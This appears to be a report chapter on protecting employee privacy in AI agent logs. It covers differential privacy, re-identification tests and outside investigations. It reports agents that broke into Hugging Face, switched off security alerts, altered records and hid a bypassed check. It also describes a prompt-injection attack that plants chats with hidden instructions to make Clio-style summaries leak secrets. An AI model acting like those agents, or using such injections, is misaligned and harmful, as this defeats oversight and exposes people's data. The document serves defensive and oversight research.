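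Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI has previewed that looks for abuse across related sessions by business customers. It is meant to keep OpenAI's staff from seeing the customers' prompts, even in serious cases. A provider can respond to an automated finding by suspending the account or asking the customer to investigate. The example company is its own customer, so someone on its staff has to read the session to decide whether the agent or the employee went too far.

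The company could do the work in two runs. The first produces the monthly table and deletes each session's answers once software has counted them. The second checks only whether the agent got past a block without permission, and keeps the record numbers of the sessions where the answer is yes. Those sessions go into the central reviewers' queue alongside the monitor's flags, with the same coded copies and access log.

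How much privacy employees lose depends on the model's accuracy. Twenty false cases a month would add little to the reviewers' reading, but 200 would make them open about twice as many innocent flagged sessions as before, unless the two lists overlapped. The company could reduce the extra reading by sending on only sessions where the agent also hid the block from its user, as Ruth's did, but it would then miss an agent that broke in and admitted it.

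A second run is also easy to extend. Once the software can trace one answer to a session, a manager may ask it to show, for example, who abandons tasks or needs the most help. The company should allow record numbers only for questions that fit its safety purpose, and two people should approve each new question, as they do any change to the monitor's instructions. The notice to staff has to mention both runs, because employees who know only about a monthly table without names wouldn't expect one of the answers behind it to lead a reviewer to their session.

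## Testing whether a report gives away people or secrets

A report that meets the minimum group sizes and passes the privacy scoring can still let a colleague work out who did what. The example company should therefore try to work this out from its own report before anyone outside the safety team sees it.

### Writing down the threat

A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, testers who find nothing can't explain what they have ruled out. In August 2026 Anthropic published a threat model for Anthropic Insights, the tool formerly named Clio, together with data from three outside research projects. The threat model lists four harms, and the last column below applies them to the example company.

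| Harm | Anthropic's example | At the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Identity linkage: tying a person to something they discussed with the AI | A named person used Claude to discuss bankruptcy | Ruth asked an agent to skip Gareth's check |
| Attribute disclosure: learning a sensitive fact about a person | Someone has a serious medical condition | Gareth has moved to the restricted team |
| Small-group disclosure: learning something about all members of a small group | Members of one local congregation | One team resents its director |
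| Organisational disclosure: learning an organisation's private plans | A company's unannounced product | Osprey's March launch |

The attacker in this model is an outsider based on the "motivated intruder" in the UK regulator's guidance, a competent person who will use any public source to identify someone. Anthropic also gives the intruder the most capable AI models and full knowledge of its method. It sets no fixed number of candidates that counts as a successful attack. Narrowing a cluster to 20 real people is a minor problem if the cluster is about swimming but a serious one if it is about ending a relationship.

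### What the Imperial College testers found

Anthropic gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London the threat model and the clusters from three studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with more available if needed. They did not re-identify anyone, but they traced one cluster, with high confidence, to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description included distinctive wording from the tool that its users shared.

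Anthropic does not count this as a violation, since the link led to no identifiable person, small group or organisation. It also considers private tools very unlikely to show up this way, because many unrelated users would have to share one and the studies excluded business customers. But staff at the example company work on private tools all day. Wording from an internal tool would reveal which team owns it, and wording from Osprey's files could describe the secret method.

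Anthropic plans to substantially raise its minimum number of users, change how the tool writes descriptions, and run the testers' linking method on future releases. The test is good evidence that an outsider with modest resources would struggle to identify Claude's users from that release, but a rival that wanted a training method might spend far more than $1,000.

### A colleague knows more than an outsider

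Anthropic's threat model excludes the company's own internal use of the tool. That makes sense for a public release, but it leaves out colleagues, the readers who matter most when the logs come from staff. They have the staff directory, the calendar and what they have learned about each other over the years, while an outsider has to start with the web.

Suppose the manager's productivity study sets its own minimum of ten employees, and the software produces this cluster:

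> **Reconcile failed payments after switching providers** (12 employees, 640 sessions). Users corrected mismatched records, often late in the evening, and objected to changed deadlines.

The description names nobody, and to an outsider it could fit thousands of firms. But everyone at the company knows that only one team changed payment provider that spring, and can list its 12 members. The team's director now knows that the team works late and resents the deadlines, and can hold this against all 12 without finding out who typed what.

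The minimum group size fails here because the group is a whole team, as it was with the 30 people who complained about their director. Raising the minimum to 25 would remove this cluster but not a similar one about a department of 30. A better rule would be to compare each cluster with the staff directory and merge or drop any cluster whose members mostly come from one team.

Anthropic also argues that an attacker would gain little by combining its studies, because each draws its own random sample from its own period. It would reconsider this view if it ran repeated studies. The example company's monthly table is a repeated study that covers every session, so an employee can compare editions.

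### Subtracting one report from another

Suppose the productivity study counts sessions by task, and the version for all staff lists 412 patent searches in four weeks. The head of the restricted team asks for a version that leaves out that team, and it lists 409. Both figures are far above the minimum of 50 sessions, but anyone who sees both versions can subtract to find that the restricted team ran 3 patent searches. Colleagues could infer that the company is thinking of patenting Osprey's method, and all three searches may have come from one person.

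The same subtraction works on any two reports whose coverage differs by a small group. If one report ends on Thursday and another on Friday, subtracting one from the other leaves a single day's work.

Rounding to the nearest hundred, as the monthly table does, would turn both 412 and 409 into 400. But rounding fails near a boundary, where counts of 451 and 448 become 500 and 400, which proves that the restricted team ran at least one search. It is safer to publish only one version. If the company has to leave the restricted team out of one report, it should leave the team out of every report on that subject.

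### Working out a hidden figure

Readers can also use subtraction to recover a hidden figure within one table, as with the 27 sessions missing from the monthly table. A table with both row and column totals is harder to protect. Suppose all 412 patent searches came from three departments, and the software hides only the one figure below 50. A reader can recover it by subtracting the other two figures from 412.

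| Department | Fix code | Write documents | Search patents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 120 | 2,100 | 347 | 2,567 |
| Research | 9,800 | 3,300 | 59 | 13,159 |
| Sales | 240 | 5,400 | hidden | 5,646 |
| Total | 10,160 | 10,800 | 412 | 21,372 |

Subtracting 240 and 5,400 from the Sales total gives 6. The patent column also gives 6, since 412 − 347 − 59 = 6. Hiding the 240 as well would not help, because a reader could work it out from the "Fix code" column and then find the 6.

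The software would have to hide the code and patent figures for both Sales and Legal. A reader could then work out only that Sales ran between 0 and 246 patent searches. But this hides four of the table's nine figures to protect one small number, so it would be better to merge Legal and Sales into one row or leave out the totals.

### Differential privacy

Each of these rules blocks a known attack. Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about one protected record, whatever method or outside knowledge they use.

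Take two versions of the logs, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one contains a session the other lacks. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε protects privacy more strictly. At ε = 1, no result can be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely with Ruth's session in the logs as without it. A colleague who thought there was an even chance that her session was in a count could be at most 73% sure after reading the report. Many systems use a looser version, which adds a tiny number δ to the right-hand side.

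The usual way to protect a count is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number *x* drawn with probability density

*p*(*x*) = (ε / 2Δ) × e^(−ε|*x*| / Δ)

Here Δ is the most that adding or removing one protected unit, such as a session, can change the true count. The probability density at any published value therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × Δ/ε.

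The result depends heavily on what the company protects. The ranges below cover 95% of cases at ε = 1.

| Protected unit | Δ | Standard deviation | A count of 412 becomes | A count of 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session | 1 | 1.4 | 409 to 415 | 0 to 6 |
| One employee with up to 50 sessions | 50 | 71 | 262 to 562 | −147 to 153 |

Adding noise to protect single sessions leaves the 412 accurate to within 1%, but it doesn't hide the 3 well. If the restricted team had run no patent searches, the noise would have produced a figure of 3 or more only 2.5% of the time. The guarantee is also weaker if one person ran all three searches, because the factor of 2.7 becomes e³, or about 20.

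Employee-level protection hides the 3 completely but makes the 412 nearly useless. The subtraction attack also fails, because each published figure has its own noise and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 100, compared with 2 under session-level protection.

#### Protecting the employee with less noise

The company can limit how much any one person adds to a total, as *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* proposes. If each employee counts for at most five patent searches, the standard deviation of the noise falls from 71 to 7, although the total then undercounts heavy users' searches. It is simpler to count employees instead of sessions. Nobody can change that count by more than one, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 protects all of a person's sessions. This is also the count most managers want, because they want to know how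 many staff use agents for a task.

Privacy budgets add up across figures and across months. The earlier table on access restrictions has six rows, and one employee could appear in all of them. Protecting that person across the table at ε = 1 requires a Δ of 6 and noise with a standard deviation of about 8.5. Publishing twelve such tables a year brings an employee's total ε to 12, which allows a factor of about 160,000 and is a very weak guarantee. Keeping the whole year at ε = 1 would raise the standard deviation to about 102. The count of 1,720 employees whose agents stopped and told them about a block would still be usable, with a range of 1,504 to 1,936, but the count of 260 whose sessions the model couldn't judge would range from 44 to 476.

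### Attacks on written summaries

Adding noise can protect the counts in an aggregate report, but much of the report is text written by a model. Clio protects this text with instructions to its models, minimum cluster sizes and a final privacy score. Annamalai and colleagues tried to get past all of these layers at once.

Their attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease. The attacker writes chats that repeat the known facts so that the clustering step groups them with the target's chat. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49. If the target's chat joins them, the cluster has just enough members for Clio to publish it. Otherwise, Clio drops it. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions telling Clio's models to keep the attacker's text intact and to name the disease in the description.

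Annamalai and colleagues tried this on a local copy of Clio with 100 invented medical chats mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for an attacker who guessed without seeing the report. With Alibaba's Qwen models, the attacker was right for 81%. A more cautious attacker, who answered only when a description clearly matched, answered for 17% of targets with Claude and 65% with Qwen, and at least 98% of those answers were right.

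Larger sets of chats give more protection. When Clio ran on Claude with 100,000 chats and the attacker knew five symptoms, only 2% of the targets were exposed, although every answer was still correct. The Claude models in these tests were Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4.5, and current models may be better at ignoring hidden instructions.

The model that scores Clio's descriptions for privacy flagged none of the 163 clusters from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and gave more than half of them its top privacy score. It treated age, gender and common illnesses as not identifying, although together they identified the target.

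The attack also works on coding sessions. In 56 of 100 test chats, the attacker recovered a 24-character access key knowing only the company's name and the type of app. The test chats asked the model to reproduce the key unchanged, which made the attack easier, but the database password in Ruth's log is the same kind of secret.

#### Could an employee do this?

Anthropic considers it possible to plant conversations but says the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". An outsider wouldn't know the research question or the dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the researchers who design a study, and people close to them, could know its details.

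Most of Anthropic's reasons don't hold inside the example company. Employees know that the monthly report covers every session, and the notice to staff explains its purpose. An engineer who runs 40 agents a day could plant 49 sessions in little more than a day. The main barrier is then the requirement for 25 different employees, which works only if the software counts people, not accounts, since one engineer's agents may run under dozens of automated accounts.

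#### Leaks without an attacker

A summary can also leak information when the tool quotes its sources. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted unique strings, such as invented e-mail addresses, in 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations. When the summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings leaked at least one. A minimum cluster size of 25 and pattern-based redaction cut the leaks to zero and the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

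The zero is limited evidence that the report protects secrets, because Mehta's redaction rules included patterns for the planted strings. Those rules would not catch a secret that a model had paraphrased, as Ruth's agent did with Osprey's method.

### Does a formal guarantee cost too much accuracy?

Tamkin and colleagues chose layered safeguards partly because formal guarantees are hard to apply to rich descriptions. Early accuracy results supported that choice. In Urania, Liu and colleagues add noise to cluster centre positions and keyword counts as well as cluster sizes.

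In a public collection of chats, Urania with its noise switched off found 91% of the topics that an ordinary pipeline found. It found 72% with an ε of 10 for the clustering step and 8% with an ε of 2, while the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The descriptions also became vaguer. For example, a chat in which someone asked whether the assistant spoke Russian ended up under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

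Even so, AI judges preferred Urania's descriptions to the ordinary ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons. This is weak evidence that Urania's are useful, because both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a judge scored them separately. Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would notice the missing detail.

Newer methods lose less quality to noise. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) avoids clustering lists of numbers, the step that suffers most from noise. It counts keywords, adds noise to the counts, and keeps only the keywords whose counts exceed a threshold. A model then proposes topics from those keywords. A stricter privacy budget leaves CALLIOPE with fewer keywords and broader topics, whereas it makes Urania's groups partly random. CALLIOPE did better than Urania on tests that considered cluster names or known topic labels, and about as well on grouping alone.

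In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) start from the questions an analyst wants to answer and publish an artificial table with similar statistics to the real data. On public chats, the table's answers to questions with a definite answer were on average 12.7 percentage points more accurate than those of the best private alternative. The method does badly on conversations that move through many topics, which is a drawback for day-long agent runs.

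Google has also used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04 for each conversation. At that level, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular conversation was in the data could become at most 51% sure. The analysis still produced about 830 clusters of at least 50 conversations, with titles as specific as "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing".

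The accuracy objection is therefore much weaker for a service with millions of users, but it remains strong for the example company. A small company's counts need just as much noise as a large one's. Colleagues can also do more harm than strangers, so the company needs to protect all of an employee's conversations together, while Google protected each conversation separately. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also treat their own figures as directional, because nobody could check the model's labels against the conversations.

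A weak guarantee may still help. Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack on Urania at ε = 25, which allows a factor of about 72 billion, too large to guarantee anything in practice. The cautious attacker's answers had always been right against Clio with Claude models, but against Urania they were right only 48% of the time, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease into the description. At ε = 50 they were right 65% of the time, and with Qwen models they were always right.

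The example company could use differential privacy for regular counts of employees, where the noise is tolerable, and keep the cluster descriptions inside the safety team, whose reviewers already handle sensitive sessions. It can't rely on differential privacy to protect trade secrets. Osprey's method appears in thousands of sessions from 150 people, so removing any one person's sessions would hardly change a description of the method, and differential privacy wouldn't prevent the company from publishing that description.

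Differential privacy also protects only the published result, so staff who run the software may still be able to read the sessions. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a Google system that addresses this by using secure hardware along with the language model and the noise.

### A test before each release

The company can run six tests on each draft. The tests that use planted, invented sessions run on a separate copy of the pipeline, so these sessions don't distort the real counts.

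| Test | What happens | The release stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Software compares every figure with the others in the draft and in all earlier reports | A difference isolates a group below the minimum size |
| Hidden figures | Software calculates the lowest and highest value that each hidden figure could have | The two are fewer than 50 apart |
| Planted secrets | Safety staff add 100 invented sessions containing names, passwords and project details | Any of these details appears, quoted or reworded |
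| Planted crowd | 49 sessions from 24 test accounts imitate one invented employee's session | The description reveals that employee's secret |
| Colleagues | Three employees from different teams try to name the people behind each description | They correctly name a person or a team |
| Trade secrets | Someone cleared for Osprey reads the draft | A reader could learn something about the method |

The planted secrets should include details that the redaction rules have no pattern for, such as a method described in ordinary words. If none of the 100 appears, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the leak rate for such secrets at 3%, so the company should keep combining results across months.

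The colleague test would have caught the payments cluster within minutes. The testers may use the staff directory, the calendar and old reports. A language model on a closed server should try the same task with the same material. The safety team can mix ten invented descriptions into the draft to see how often testers confidently name an unrelated team. Only the legal department can check the guesses about real descriptions, because it holds the key to the codes. It should tell the safety team which descriptions failed but not whom the testers named.

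When a draft fails, the company can merge rows, reword a description or drop it. It must then rerun all six tests, because merging two rows may give someone a new way to work out a hidden figure by subtraction. Dropping a row can also be a clue. If a row on payments work appears every month but vanishes the month the team falls out with its director, colleagues may guess why. The company should therefore choose the rows in advance and keep them the same for a year. It should also keep a list of every figure it has published, including corrected ones, because it will need them for the next month's subtraction test.

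## Giving outside investigators access

The example company can test its reports for leaks, but outsiders still have to trust its account of which sessions the reports cover. A regulator, a safety researcher or the victim of a break-in may want to check that account. AI developers tried two ways of allowing this in 2026. Anthropic let researchers ask questions about its customers' conversations and gave them only the totals, while OpenAI let investigators into its offices to read its agents' transcripts.

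### Asking questions without reading the records

Anthropic began its pilot in February 2026 with three groups it already knew: a Stanford lab that studies how people work with AI, an Oxford lab that studies how people feel while using it, and METR. Anthropic (2026) believes the pilot was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data. Each study went through six steps.

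1. The researchers wrote their questions. Anthropic's staff helped to phrase them so that Anthropic Insights could answer them, and checked for legal risks.
2. Anthropic ran the questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI chats, where the researchers could compare the tool's answers with the conversations.
3. The researchers revised their questions, and Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the final version.
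4. The tool answered the questions for about 250,000 real conversations from April and May 2026.
5. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description, altered or removed some, and sent the researchers the rest with the tallies.
6. The researchers had about 60 days to write up their results. Anthropic checked the drafts for accuracy and asked for some corrections to descriptions of its method.

The contracts limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, its own confidential information, research accuracy and anything that could help people break its usage rules. The researchers could publish findings that Anthropic disliked. The Stanford lab, for instance, reported that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo.

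Anthropic published how much its staff altered or removed.

| Study | Share of clusters altered or removed | Share of conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude one question, which Anthropic dropped because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading clusters. Staff withheld a cluster showing misuse of Claude only if it described how users had got around the safeguards, and they told the researchers why. The withheld shares are small, but somebody studying weaknesses in those safeguards would have lost the clusters they most needed.

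The pilot is weak evidence about employees' logs. All the conversations came from people with individual accounts, and the Claude Code users had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Employees have less choice about sharing their data, and colleagues could recognise them from their logs.

The example company could still copy the procedure. An outside evaluator could write the questions for the monthly table on access restrictions and test them on the invented practice records, which contain no employee's words. The evaluator could also supply 100 invented sessions for the company to mix into the month's 200,000. Suppose an agent gets past a block in 40 of them and the tool finds 30 of those. The evaluator would know that the tool misses about a quarter of such cases, provided the invented sessions resemble real ones and staff can't pick them out.

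Querying is slow because the company has to review every new set of results for privacy. The outside groups therefore could not keep rewording their questions as Anthropic's own teams do. Incident investigators also need to find things they would not have thought to ask about.

### Reading the transcripts in OpenAI's offices

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company invited three researchers from AI safety nonprofits to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They could study the logs only inside OpenAI's San Francisco offices, according to The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The two sides planned one two-day visit, and OpenAI then invited the team back twice.

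| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Little with confidence, because they didn't know how complete the set was |
| 5 and 6 August | The same 285 or so | The set held only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | The set held a bit over 90% of the activity on the agents' message board |

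OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. On 3 August the investigators proposed a broader set, but offered to go ahead without it if their report could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted because it expected the broader set to take a long time to assemble. After the second visit, it ran a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. Cotra told reporters that the team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day there. A report written after the planned two days would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

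#### Checking that nothing is missing

The investigators could measure the gap because the message board was a record separate from the transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript where an agent wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found only three of those in the early set of transcripts. OpenAI found six with a more detailed search, then estimated from a larger sample that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. With the final set, an AI agent traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action and six more to an agent, leaving one unexplained.

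An investigator at the example company could do the same with the version-control system, which records every change to the code. The investigator would pick 100 changes made by agents and ask for the session behind each one. If the company produced all 100, the rule of three would put the share of missing sessions, among those that changed code, at no more than 3%. If someone deleted Ruth's session, the edit to `/shared/lib/validate.py` would have no session behind it. The check can't cover sessions in which an agent only read files, because those sessions leave no change to trace.

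#### The terms

OpenAI set the investigation's dates as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. These limits excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the cybersecurity test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI had responded well. METR had wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The team could not run the model behind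 about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either.

OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to contradict this. But the attestation covers only what OpenAI did to the records, and the agents had altered some of them. The investigators also had to rely on AI models to read most of the material, and these models make errors.

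Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim passages of the agents' chain of thought. OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others, put the paraphrases in curly brackets and marked the parts they were unsure of. Readers can't check a paraphrase against the original, so a small change of wording, such as replacing Ruth's "skip" with "disable", could mislead them.

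Unlike these test transcripts, the example company's logs contain what Ruth wrote about Gareth, so an outside investigator should start with the coded copies, as the company's own reviewers do.

### What a redaction statement can assure

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms of their work. The report therefore opens with a redaction summary statement, in which the investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

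When OpenAI removed a passage, it and the investigators tried to agree on how to describe the gap. One note, for example, records that OpenAI cut some context about how the main model was trained and used. If they had failed to agree on how to describe an important gap, the statement at the top would have had to disclose it, so OpenAI could not hide the investigators' opinion that a deletion mattered.

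The statement covers only what OpenAI cut from the report, so it gives no assurance about records the investigators never saw. It also depends on the seven agreed questions, and a fact irrelevant to those could still matter a great deal to a company that the agents had attacked along the way. Readers can't see the deleted text, so they have to trust the investigators' judgment of what is important.

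METR (2026) gave readers more detail in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, examining the report's five redactions one by one. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, and METR found that one of the four contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk. Checking every redaction is practical when there are five but would be much harder in a report with hundreds.

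#### When most of the evidence is missing

METR's next large assessment at Anthropic shows that a redaction statement can do little when the company removes a lot of material. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They had access to data on training and computing power, test scores of unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, concluding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

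Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and say that the redactions mattered. Its redaction summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, points readers to a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

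Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was studying.

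That defence is reasonable when the evidence is a list of what speeds up AI research, but much weaker for a review of agent logs. The example company could remove every detail of Osprey's training method from an investigator's report, and readers would still learn that an agent had switched off a shared check and had not reported it.

### Does the company's control undo independence?

Some critics thought OpenAI's terms had left out the most serious part of the incident. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist was one of the three investigators, told reporters that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened. He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argued that investigators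 get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the makers of those systems also care about their intellectual property.

The terms also give investigators a reason to soften their criticism. A company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite its writers back, and they know this even if the company never threatens them.

Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that, while drafting the report, they were aware they might discourage AI developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledged that this had influenced their judgement calls on drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. They had also changed the emphasis and tone of some passages after feedback from OpenAI.

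Their reply is partly convincing, because they had no legal power to enter the building. If they had refused the terms, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's own account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, compared the two reports. OpenAI's covered the full two months but left out the specific prompt given to the agents and quoted none of their messages. The outsiders' report gave much more detail on how the agents had worked together. However, the footnote also supports much of the critics' case, since readers can't tell which sentences the investigators softened. Readers can rely more on the investigators' account of what the transcripts contain than on the report's tone or any impression it gives of events outside the dates it covers.

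Firmer terms may not scare companies away. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's agreement, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lets OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

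Other terms drew the same criticism as in the summer. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection" and chooses which employees Apollo's assessors can speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

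Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it could exclude an honest employee's account that differs from the company's.

Money can also compromise an investigator. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as the first of its "embedded evaluators", outsiders meant to have access like an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business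 with the company they evaluate.

Air-accident investigation is a useful comparison because the US National Transportation Safety Board can demand records without waiting for an invitation. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts, but the board writes the findings. US law also protects the people on cockpit voice recordings by forbidding the board from releasing the audio, and the board publishes only the parts of the transcript that are relevant to the accident. No comparable body exists for AI incidents, but a similar rule for AI logs would let investigators read everything an employee told her agent while keeping her opinion of a colleague out of the report.

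### What the law requires in late 2026

Neither California nor the EU requires an AI company to let independent researchers read its employees' logs. Both require large developers to report some information about risks to officials, and both have rules on redaction.

#### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its strictest duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, these companies must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

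The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A switched-off validation check would normally fall far below that threshold. The office also receives the company's summary but not the logs behind it, so officials can't sample sessions themselves.

Companies must also report certain critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents that switched off OpenAI's security alerts come close to this description, but the catastrophic risk requirement would exclude many such cases.

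SB 53 lets a developer protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security by redacting the documents it has to publish. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The example company deletes most logs after one year, so if it quoted Ruth in a document covered by the law and then redacted the quote, it would have to keep her words for four years longer than her session. It should leave employees' words out of such documents from the start.

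#### The European Union

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, as a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each such model. They may redact the model report only where national security law requires it, but they can remove commercially sensitive details from any summary released to the public.

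Signatories also agree to use independent outside evaluators for these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches and finds no qualified evaluator. The code mainly covers model testing, so it does not give evaluators a right to read records of staff use. Its duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, and it is unclear how far they cover a model used only inside the company.

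Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These powers are closer to an air-accident investigator's than any in California, but the AI Act directs them at models rather than company logs.

#### Data-protection law

A company that voluntarily invites investigators also has to follow the rules on employees' data. The example company's purpose statement mentions courts and regulators but not invited investigators, so the company needs to add them and tell staff before the first visit. If an investigator in California read the Dublin office's logs on a screen, this would count as sending personal data abroad under the GDPR, which requires a legal safeguard such as standard contract terms approved by the European Commission.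 It would be simpler for the investigator to read the logs in Dublin.

### Remote queries and secure enclaves

Technical tools could let an outside investigator check more while seeing less of the company's data. In a remote query, the investigator sends a program to the company, whose staff inspect it, run it on the real data, and return only the result. Anthropic's pilot was a version of this in which a model answered the investigator's questions.

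OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for this purpose, has tried it with the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and Dailymotion. Researchers wrote their code using invented data in the same format as the real data, so they could find mistakes without seeing anybody's records. The example company's practice records could be used in the same way.

With a remote query, the company sees the investigator's questions and could prepare for them. The investigator also can't be sure that the company ran the program unchanged.

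A secure enclave deals with both. It is a protected part of a computer whose contents stay encrypted, so even the people who run the machine can't read them. The processor can also sign a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the program inside. If an outside evaluator wants to search the example company's logs using a secret set of descriptions of misbehaviour, the two sides first agree on a search program that can output only a count. The company loads its encrypted logs, the evaluator sends its encrypted descriptions, and each releases its key only after the attestation proves that the agreed program is running. The evaluator gets the count without seeing Ruth's session, and the company never learns what the evaluator was looking for.

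OpenMined has tried this arrangement with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. The trial used a small public model and public test questions in place of secret ones, so it showed that the procedure could work but not that it would withstand a determined attack. Google's system of secure hardware and added noise has run on real users' data, but for Google's own staff rather than an outside investigator.

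Enclaves can fail if someone has physical access to the server. In 2025 several academic teams attached cheap equipment to a server's memory and extracted secrets from enclaves on current Intel and AMD processors. One attack recovered attestation signing keys, which would let a dishonest operator forge attestations. An evaluator should therefore insist on a server in a building that the company doesn't control.

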